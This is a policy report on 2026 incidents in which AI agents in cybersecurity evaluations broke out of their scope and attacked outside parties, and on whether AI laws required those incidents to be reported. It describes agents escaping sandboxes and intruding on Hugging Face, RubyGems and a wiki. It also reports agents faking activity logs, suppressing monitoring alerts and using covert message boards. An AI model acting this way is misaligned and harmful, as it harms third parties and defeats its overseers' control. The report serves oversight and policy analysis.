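# Reporting and public disclosure of AI cyber operations that exceed their authority

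## What does it mean for an AI cyber operation to exceed its authority?

An AI cyber operation exceeds its authority when an AI agent, while testing or attacking computer systems, does something without permission from anyone entitled to give it. The agent might break into a company that has no part in the exercise, or keep working after the agreed hours. In July and August 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against parties outside those tests. These disclosures turned a fairly obscure matter of testing practice into a public policy question about what the organisation behind such an agent must report, to whom, and how soon.

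An *agent* is an AI model set up to take a series of actions on computers with little or no human direction. A chatbot asked how to test a web server writes an answer, while an agent given the job connects to the server, reads the response, chooses its next command and continues. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. A *cyber operation* is any attempt to probe, enter, change or disrupt a computer system, whether for testing, defence or attack. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent, which may be an AI developer, an evaluator such as AISI, a security firm or a state body.

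### Evaluations and sandboxes

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the three disclosures, noted that none of the incidents happened in ordinary commercial use. They all happened in *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can or will do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common type, the capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario, hides secret information (the flag) on another machine, and leaves the model to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds.

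Evaluators usually run these exercises inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. The degree of isolation varies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as cloud-hosted virtual machines that carry out a model's commands but restrict which programs it may use and how far the effects can reach. OpenAI also switches off internet access for some tasks. AISI deliberately left internet access on because, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), the agents needed it to download tools and a capable human attacker would have it too. The sandbox therefore only had to keep the agents away from AISI's other systems.

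Evaluators also tend to switch off protections that the models' public versions have. Anthropic's released models, for instance, run alongside *classifiers*, automatic filters that check inputs and outputs and block things like malware development. With a filter on, a poor score might mean only that the filter worked, and the developer would learn little about what the model could do without it. OpenAI (2026) says it leaves such filters off to estimate a model's maximum capability, and AISI gives much the same reason.

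That reason is sound, but it means that most of the protection comes from the sandbox and the instructions. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Cyber evaluations also reward persistence and finding ways round obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times, so rare behaviour has many chances to appear. In its first review, Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs.

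### Who can give permission

The *scope* of an operation is the set of targets, actions, network limits and times that its permission covers. An *out-of-scope action* is anything an agent does outside that scope, whether or not it causes harm. For example, an agent that enters a stranger's server without permission has acted out of scope even if it changes no files. An out-of-scope action that could have caused harm but did not is a *near miss*.

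Security testing under contract has the most settled rules about permission. In a *penetration test*, a client asks testers to attack its systems to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The client can permit this because it owns the systems. A 2008 guide from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends writing the terms into a plan before testing starts. The plan lists which systems testers may and may not touch (NIST's example of an excluded system is a payroll database too important to risk). It sets out the permitted activities and working hours, and it names the prohibited activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". It also covers what happens if the testers cause or discover an incident, including who can let testing restart. According to NIST, if some of the client's systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too.

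*APTS*, a 2026 standard for autonomous testing tools from the software-security foundation OWASP, devotes 26 of its 173 requirements to setting and enforcing the boundaries of a test. Even its lowest tier requires a platform to stay within scope and let people stop it immediately. Nobody certifies compliance, though, and vendors may assess themselves.

A developer or evaluator running its own test mostly gives itself permission, since it controls the sandbox and the fictional targets and may attack them as it likes. Sometimes several organisations share the job. A developer may let an outside evaluator use a model with the filters off, or it may write the instructions while another firm builds the test environment. Anthropic worked with a firm called Irregular in this way, and attributes the open internet connection in its tests to a misunderstanding between them.

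A military or intelligence agency usually gets permission for a cyber operation from its own state, not from the target's owner. The law gives the agency its powers, and a commander, minister or court approves the particular operation. An AI agent exceeds its authority when it goes beyond what they approved, even though the target's owner would have objected to the whole operation.

Outside state operations, an operator can set an agent's task but cannot authorise it to enter a system that belongs to someone else, however loosely the prompt is worded. If an evaluator tells an agent to look for the flag anywhere and the agent enters a hospital's network, the hospital has not consented, and the entry may well be a crime under computer-misuse law.

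### How an agent gets outside its scope

An AI agent most plainly exceeds its authority when it attacks the wrong target. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, and the agent attacked the real company. An agent can also take a forbidden action against the right target, such as deleting records in a database that the client only wanted it to inspect. Time limits get less attention, but clients may restrict risky tests to quiet hours, and an agent can keep running past them unless someone stops it. Access can also outlast the run that created it. AISI found agents using accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

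Unintended spread occurs when an action affects systems that the agent did not target. Software that an Anthropic model put online during a test was available for about an hour and in that time ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not targeted. Unintended spread is hard to report because the operator may not be able to identify every victim.

Whether the agent passed a limit that someone had set is a separate question. OpenAI had given its agents no direct internet access, but they got out anyway. AISI had allowed internet access and never told the agents not to use it against real people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Lowenstein Sandler warns that anyone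 who conflates these failures will choose the wrong remedy, which seems right. A stronger sandbox would not have helped AISI, for example, because its agents never tried to break out of theirs.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded from the prompt AISI had published that the models found loopholes but broke no rules. That is a fair reading of the prompt, but the prompt was not the only source of limits. GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, and the people one agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test.

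Clear limits help to restrain an agent, though probably not equally with every model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, with and without a working barrier, a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Anthropic's later work gives that view some support. In July the company had called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure in the models' behaviour, but by September it had decided that it had trusted too much in what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted the models from points inside the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when they gave it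 unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false.

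### An invented example

Suppose a chain of bookshops hires a security firm to test its web server on four nights, Monday to Thursday, and the firm gives the job to an AI agent. The chain's website gets its stock levels from the database of its supplier, a book wholesaler. On Tuesday night the agent goes beyond the web server into the wholesaler's database and copies the records of 400 customers. An engineer at the firm discovers this in the logs on Friday morning.

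The bookshop had permission to look up stock in that database, but no right to let anybody attack it. It therefore could not authorize the firm to attack the database, and the firm could not authorize the agent. The wholesaler could have given written consent, but nobody asked for it.

| Party | What it authorised | What it knows at noon on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | Tests of its own web server, Monday to Thursday nights | That the test has finished |
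| Security firm | The agent's task, within the bookshop's permission | That its agent entered the database and copied 400 records |
| Wholesaler | Nothing | Nothing |
| The 400 customers | Nothing | Nothing |

The wholesaler and its customers are *affected parties*, meaning people or organisations whose system, account or data an out-of-scope action touched. How the agent got into the database makes little difference to them, and the wholesaler mainly needs to know that its records have gone. The firm has to find the cause so that it can fix the right thing. The agent may have entered the database even though the plan named it as off limits, or the firm may have failed to pass the plan's limits on to the agent or typed in the wrong range of addresses.

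### Who hears about it, and when

The firm's contract probably obliges it to tell the bookshop, but telling the bookshop doesn't help the wholesaler. A *notification* is a warning given directly to an affected party. Here, the firm would call the wholesaler, who could then secure the database and look for other damage. A *report* is an account given to a public authority or oversight body, usually in confidence. The firm might send one to a data-protection regulator. *Public disclosure* is an account that anyone can read, such as a blog post.

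People use these words loosely, but an operator who has done one of these things has not necessarily done the others. A blog post that leaves out the wholesaler's name might teach other testers something without the wholesaler ever learning of the incident, and a confidential report might reach neither of them. The order can also matter. AISI notified GitHub before publishing anything, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind.

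This report distinguishes four moments in an incident. *Occurrence* is when the agent acts, which in the example is Tuesday night. *Detection* is when somebody notices the intrusion, and *attribution* is when somebody connects it to a particular agent and its operator. *Notification* is when the affected party hears about it from the operator. The security firm detected and attributed the intrusion at the same time because it was reading its own agent's logs. If the wholesaler had noticed an odd login on Wednesday, it would have detected the intrusion two days before the firm did, but it still would not have known who was behind it.

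Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. In Anthropic's case, an incident from January went unnoticed until August. Legal deadlines usually run from *discovery*, the moment when the law treats the operator as knowing of an incident, and it is not obvious which moment in cases like these should count as discovery.

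In an ordinary data breach, the intruder keeps quiet, and any warning has to come from the victim or somebody who spots the stolen data. When an AI agent exceeds its authority and breaks into a system, the agent's operator has the best record of the intrusion. Hugging Face did notice for itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach in July had detected nothing. The victim may therefore not know about the intrusion, and disclosure depends on the operator, which caused it and may be blamed for it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) add in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that come forward will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

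## How did the out-of-scope operations of 2026 become known?

Most of these operations became known because someone other than the operator noticed something. Hugging Face, a victim, published first. OpenAI's admission five days later prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Outside researchers traced three more sets of actions to OpenAI's agents months after they happened. As far as is publicly known, only AISI caught its agents through its own routine monitoring. The disclosures came between July and September 2026, but the earliest known intrusion dates from January.

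### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents through an internal server meant only to supply them with software. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the run could continue.

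Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. Responders opened an incident the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told JFrog, which makes the software. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling this incident were unaware of the message board and its significance, although the team in May and the on-call staff in June had both come across it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The failure to act looks like the bigger problem, since people inside the company had seen the signs but the information didn't reach anyone who would stop the tests.

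The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected them with its own monitoring, which uses AI models to separate serious alerts from routine noise. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and draws on a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had also told the police, but it did not know which model the intruder had used or whose agents they were.

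On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later another alert at OpenAI showed that agents were breaking into the company's own cloud infrastructure, but the responders did not at first see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

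OpenAI wrote in its post of 21 July that its security team discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI discovered the intrusion into Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had found days earlier. OpenAI's responders did find the stolen credentials themselves and would probably have worked out where they came from. Hugging Face's records let them confirm the source within a day.

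More details became public over the next five weeks. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. It described the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. The August report added the warnings of May and June, a break-in at a system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, in which agents read 956 stored secrets. The public learned of the late-May sighting 92 days after it happened.

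Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changes of this sort do not show that public reporting failed, as long as the organisation dates its corrections rather than silently changing its claims. OpenAI did date its updates. The argument works well for facts that took weeks of forensic work to establish, but less well for the May sighting, which OpenAI's own staff made before the intrusion began.

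### The German wiki

The August report left out much of what OpenAI's agents had done on other people's websites. From 24 May, agents with web-research tasks used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki for programmers, to pass each other answers and advice, although they were only supposed to read from the web. *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the researchers' findings, says that the activity jumped on 16 June and that the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. A moderator started deleting about 100 pages a day, while the agents created almost 400.

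Anyone may edit DseWiki, so much of this was not an ordinary break-in. It was still out of scope, and the agents did some damage by replacing the wiki's front page nine times. The moderator could see that something was wrong but could not know for certain who was behind it. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose a name like that.

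Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the German wiki in late August while looking for traces of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Von Arx runs the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, which published its report on 4 September. Reuters also reported on the incident. OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September but, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026), did not immediately answer when asked what it had known or why it had waited.

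Reuters and OpenAI disagree about what happened inside the company. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, says that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them not to talk about it. OpenAI denies that its lawyers pressured employees or discouraged an investigation, but the accusation in Nolan's account is against executives. OpenAI also disputes that the wiki activity was hacking.

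OpenAI may have known for longer than a few weeks. Visitors from internet addresses linked to the company first reached the wiki on 21 June, 76 days before OpenAI acknowledged the incident. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits, and that the researchers took this as evidence that employees had found out and shut the agents down. That seems a reasonable reading, but the evidence is circumstantial, because server logs record the address a visit came from but do not show who read the page or whom they told.

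OpenAI's other defence is that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so did not belong in a report on it. The wiki agents were doing a different kind of task, but the August report also describes agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, which it attributes to an "unrelated research workload". OpenAI therefore included at least some activity that it considered unconnected.

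After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when the report arrived. The Commission may therefore have known about the incident before the public did.

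### RubyGems and the earlier probing of Hugging Face

The wiki report prompted volunteers to start searching. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was following up the findings within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

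The most serious of these finds concerned RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) date the first package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May. On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems noticed, closed registration to new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. A member of its security team announced a "major malicious attack" on social media. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose, because the packages mostly collected UK local government information that was already public.

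The victim detected the attack within about a week and told the public straight away, but learned who was responsible only four months later. Agents uploaded five more packages in late May and 83 more on 18 June. Kitts and colleagues published their attribution on 11 September.

Their evidence varies in strength. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, but an impostor could have arranged that. A text detector classified the packages they tested as AI-written, but this does not show whose AI wrote them. The overlap with the wiki is more persuasive. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the two groups of agents had accessed 49 of the same files, and OpenAI had already acknowledged the wiki agents as its own. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the findings, also found the similarity to the wiki the most convincing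 evidence.

OpenAI then confirmed it, saying that the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This description leaves out Kitts and colleagues' finding that the agents also tried to steal the access keys of RubyGems users. No outside party has established whether they succeeded. The flaw the agents tried to use stayed open for more than two months, until RubyGems fixed it in July without knowing of OpenAI's part in the attack.

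Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community about the attack. Willison saw two explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI had still not found the attack in its own records, or it had found it and decided to say nothing. The first now looks more likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's employees realised its agents were involved only after the Nightingale Collective had found the connection. If they are right, OpenAI spent weeks investigating what its agents had been doing without connecting them to an attack that had made the news in May.

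According to the same story, Wiedermann-Möller discovered in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who looked at the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for a way in, but saw no sign that it had worked. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, agreed that the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents.

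Here, too, OpenAI's account differs from the one in Reuters. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, while the researchers said the probing went beyond what it had described. Both are partly right, because OpenAI's August report has an entry for 13 May, but the entry describes one agent using one user's credential to look for a missing file. A reader would not have learned from it that agents had been testing Hugging Face's defences two months before the breach. OpenAI says it has since privately told Hugging Face about the activity.

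Wiedermann-Möller believes that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught this behaviour in May. He may be right, but OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs in late May, June and early July, and the evaluations continued each time. Knowing about one more incident might not have stopped them. The outside review by METR and Redwood Research would not have found the May activity either, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

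### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic started reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July it contacted Irregular, the firm that had built the test environments, and tried to contact the three affected organisations. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, but not the third.

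PyPI, the public registry for Python software, detected part of one incident when it automatically removed the malicious package that an Anthropic model had uploaded. But its systems could not identify the package as coming from a test at Anthropic, and Anthropic learned of the incident only through its own review.

Anthropic contrasted itself with OpenAI by pointing out that it had discovered the incidents in a proactive review. The contrast is fair in one respect, because no victim had complained. But Anthropic also says it began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, which came after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Without Hugging Face's monitoring, Anthropic's records from April might have gone unread for much longer.

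The review also missed an incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to pick out relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's independent review. One showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into a third party's machine in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that the model gained administrator access, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. It had tried to give up the task eight times, but a fault in the test setup prevented it. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September. By then, it had notified everyone affected, including the organisation it could not reach in July.

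Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Its recovery of every known case makes the result more convincing than July's, but it could still have missed something. Anthropic found that another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

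Anthropic's account of the damage also changed. In July it said that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials from the company it attacked and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its September summary of the same incident, it said that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had not mentioned the deletion in its first public account.

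### The AI Security Institute

AISI's agents took their 19 out-of-scope actions between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, monitoring by AISI's security team flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account on 4 August.

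The 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, so the number of runs alone does not explain the difference. However, one agent produced most of the activity, so the totals are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way.

AISI was the quickest of the operators to notice its own agents' actions, but it says that the alert came from general security monitoring and that a system built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have raised the alarm sooner. People outside AISI had also grown suspicious. A volunteer maintainer of an open-source project refused to accept an agent's malicious code, and a member of the public opened some of the code in an isolated environment to be safe. Neither had any way of knowing that the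 code came from a British government test.

### Meta and Irregular

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, apparently after the news site The Information had reported the hack. Osmonbekov's (2026) *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* gives this order of events but dates The Information's report to Thursday 6 August. That date is probably a mistake, because Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* was already citing the report on Wednesday 5 August.

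The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it breached an unidentified company and altered the company's internal systems. In its statements to Reuters and Fortune, Meta did not say when the intrusion happened, how it had found out, or when it told the victim. A spokesperson promised a full retrospective.

The firm Irregular built the environments for Meta's test and for all four of Anthropic's incidents, and all of them had an unintended internet connection. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said that there were no current open issues. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident five weeks later. This doesn't contradict Irregular's statement, since the incident dated from January, but it shows that finding out what happened during a fault can be much harder than fixing it. OpenAI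 may also have had a case, as Dubach mentions that the company described incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

When several developers share a contractor, one mistake can recur at all of them. The contractor can also warn its other clients as soon as one client discovers a problem. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Meta's incident became public nine days later. Irregular may have warned Meta, or Meta may have checked its own tests after reading Anthropic's post. Neither company's statement establishes which happened.

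### How long it took

The table uses the four moments defined earlier. The last column counts the days from the first known out-of-scope action to the first public account that named the operator. Where only a month is known, the column gives a range that covers every possible day.

| Incident | Occurrence | Detection | Attribution | Notification by the operator | Public learns who was responsible | Days |
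|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Week of 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI with Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From 24 May | June, by a moderator | Late August, by researchers; earlier inside OpenAI | No date given | 4 September, from researchers | 103 |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | From 5 May | By 12 May, by RubyGems | September, by researchers | Apparently none by 11 September | 11 September, from researchers | 129 |
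| OpenAI: probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | September, by a researcher | September, by the same researcher | After the researcher's discovery | Mid to late September, from Reuters | 121–140 |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July, by Anthropic | Same day | 27 July, except one organisation | 30 July, from Anthropic | 91–120 |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August, by Anthropic | Same time | By 9 September | 9 September, from Anthropic | 221–251 |
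| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July, by AISI | Same day | Before publication, for GitHub | 4 August, from AISI | 10 |
| Meta | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 August, from the press, then Meta | Unknown |

In five of the seven cases with known dates, it took at least three months for the public to learn who was responsible. For most of that time, the operators had not realised what their agents had done. Once they knew, they disclosed it fairly quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after identifying them, and AISI took seven days. Anthropic's fourth incident took between 9 and 39 days. The clear exception is the German wiki incident, which OpenAI knew about for at least weeks and acknowledged only after others had published it.

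Those affected detected three of OpenAI's four cases, but they could not tell whose agents were involved in any of them. Hugging Face found out within a week because OpenAI was investigating at the same time and the two companies shared their findings. RubyGems did not find out for four months, although it had much the same kind of evidence from the start.

Wikis and package registries keep public records of who posted what, which helped the outside researchers trace OpenAI's agents. The agents posted in enormous quantities, often under names that pointed to the company. Researchers won't always have such records, because an intrusion into a private company's database doesn't leave a public trail. No volunteer could have found Anthropic's four incidents by searching the web.

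The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they probably overrepresent agents that were easy to notice and operators that searched for incidents. Willison asked how many more incidents remained undiscovered, and nobody knows. Anthropic has urged other developers to do reviews like its own. A developer that has announced no incidents may have had none, may not have looked, or may have looked and missed one, as Anthropic did in July.

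## Did AI laws require these operations to be reported?

California officials decided that the state's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and the law's wording suggests that most of the other operations of 2026 did not have to be reported either. The European Union's AI Act has a broader reporting requirement, which probably did cover the break-in. But it is unclear how serious an incident must be before that requirement applies, and people disagree about whether it covers a developer's internal tests. New York and Illinois have passed laws like California's, but they take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover any of the incidents described so far.

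### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires reports from *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold but only applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, closely follows the other two laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

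All three require developers to report a *critical safety incident*. The table's details for Illinois come from the engrossed bill, the version that passed the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
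| Usual time limit | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
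| Minimum content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | Same as California | Date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description |

A report that met these requirements could be very short. OpenAI could have written that between 11 and 13 July some models in internal use left a test environment and entered another company's servers, and added a sentence explaining why this qualified. It would not have needed to name Hugging Face, say how long its staff had known about the message board, or explain who detected the intrusion. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

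California also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary could bring a break-in to the state's attention, but the duty covers assessments, not incidents, so a developer might leave the break-in out.

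### The four categories

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. It is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
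3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things the laws list: helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, either a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as theft or assault if a human did it.

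Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. California chose this deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the concessions that the bill's sponsors had made to its opponents by September 2025, which included reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". One odd result is that the category about weights would not apply if an agent copied its own weights to a stranger's server and nobody was hurt.

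### Testing the Hugging Face intrusion

The categories about stolen weights and loss of control do not apply to the July intrusion because nobody is known to have suffered physical injury. The intrusion was the kind of event the catastrophic-risk category covers, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. However, that category does not apply either, because the known damage is far below the $1 billion threshold.

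That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena break into three elements in their July analysis for the legal think tank LawAI. They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, because they got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the models might also just have used every means available to solve the task. At the time, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

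On the second element, they thought the incident arguably fell outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. A hacking test is not designed to find out whether a model will do that, so OpenAI probably could not have relied on the exclusion. News coverage has tended to make the exclusion sound broader than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

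Arnold and Llerena considered the third element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking raises the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. They thought that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition of catastrophic risk.

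### What later evidence changes

The case for deception became stronger after July. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A false log is deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word, and the developer is the party it would most obviously deceive. OpenAI could reply that the false logs were meant only to mislead the automated program that graded the agents' work, and that a grader is neither a control nor a monitor. That reply would be hard to defend if OpenAI's staff used the same logs to supervise the tests.

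The case for the third element is also stronger than Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and, in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), described it as evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. If OpenAI learned from the attack that its models were more dangerous than it had thought, the attack arguably demonstrated an increased risk. However, the statute does not specify a baseline, which could be the level of risk the developer had assumed, the risk from its earlier models, or the risk from any model already on the market. The increased risk must also be one of catastrophe, which may be hard to show because these agents were trying to steal the answers to a test.

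The fourth category arguably applied, and a cautious developer might well have filed a report, but it isn't clear that OpenAI broke the law by not filing one.

A later disclosure seems to fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary internal work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, but it would still be unclear whether the incident met the catastrophic-risk element. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

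### The state's answer

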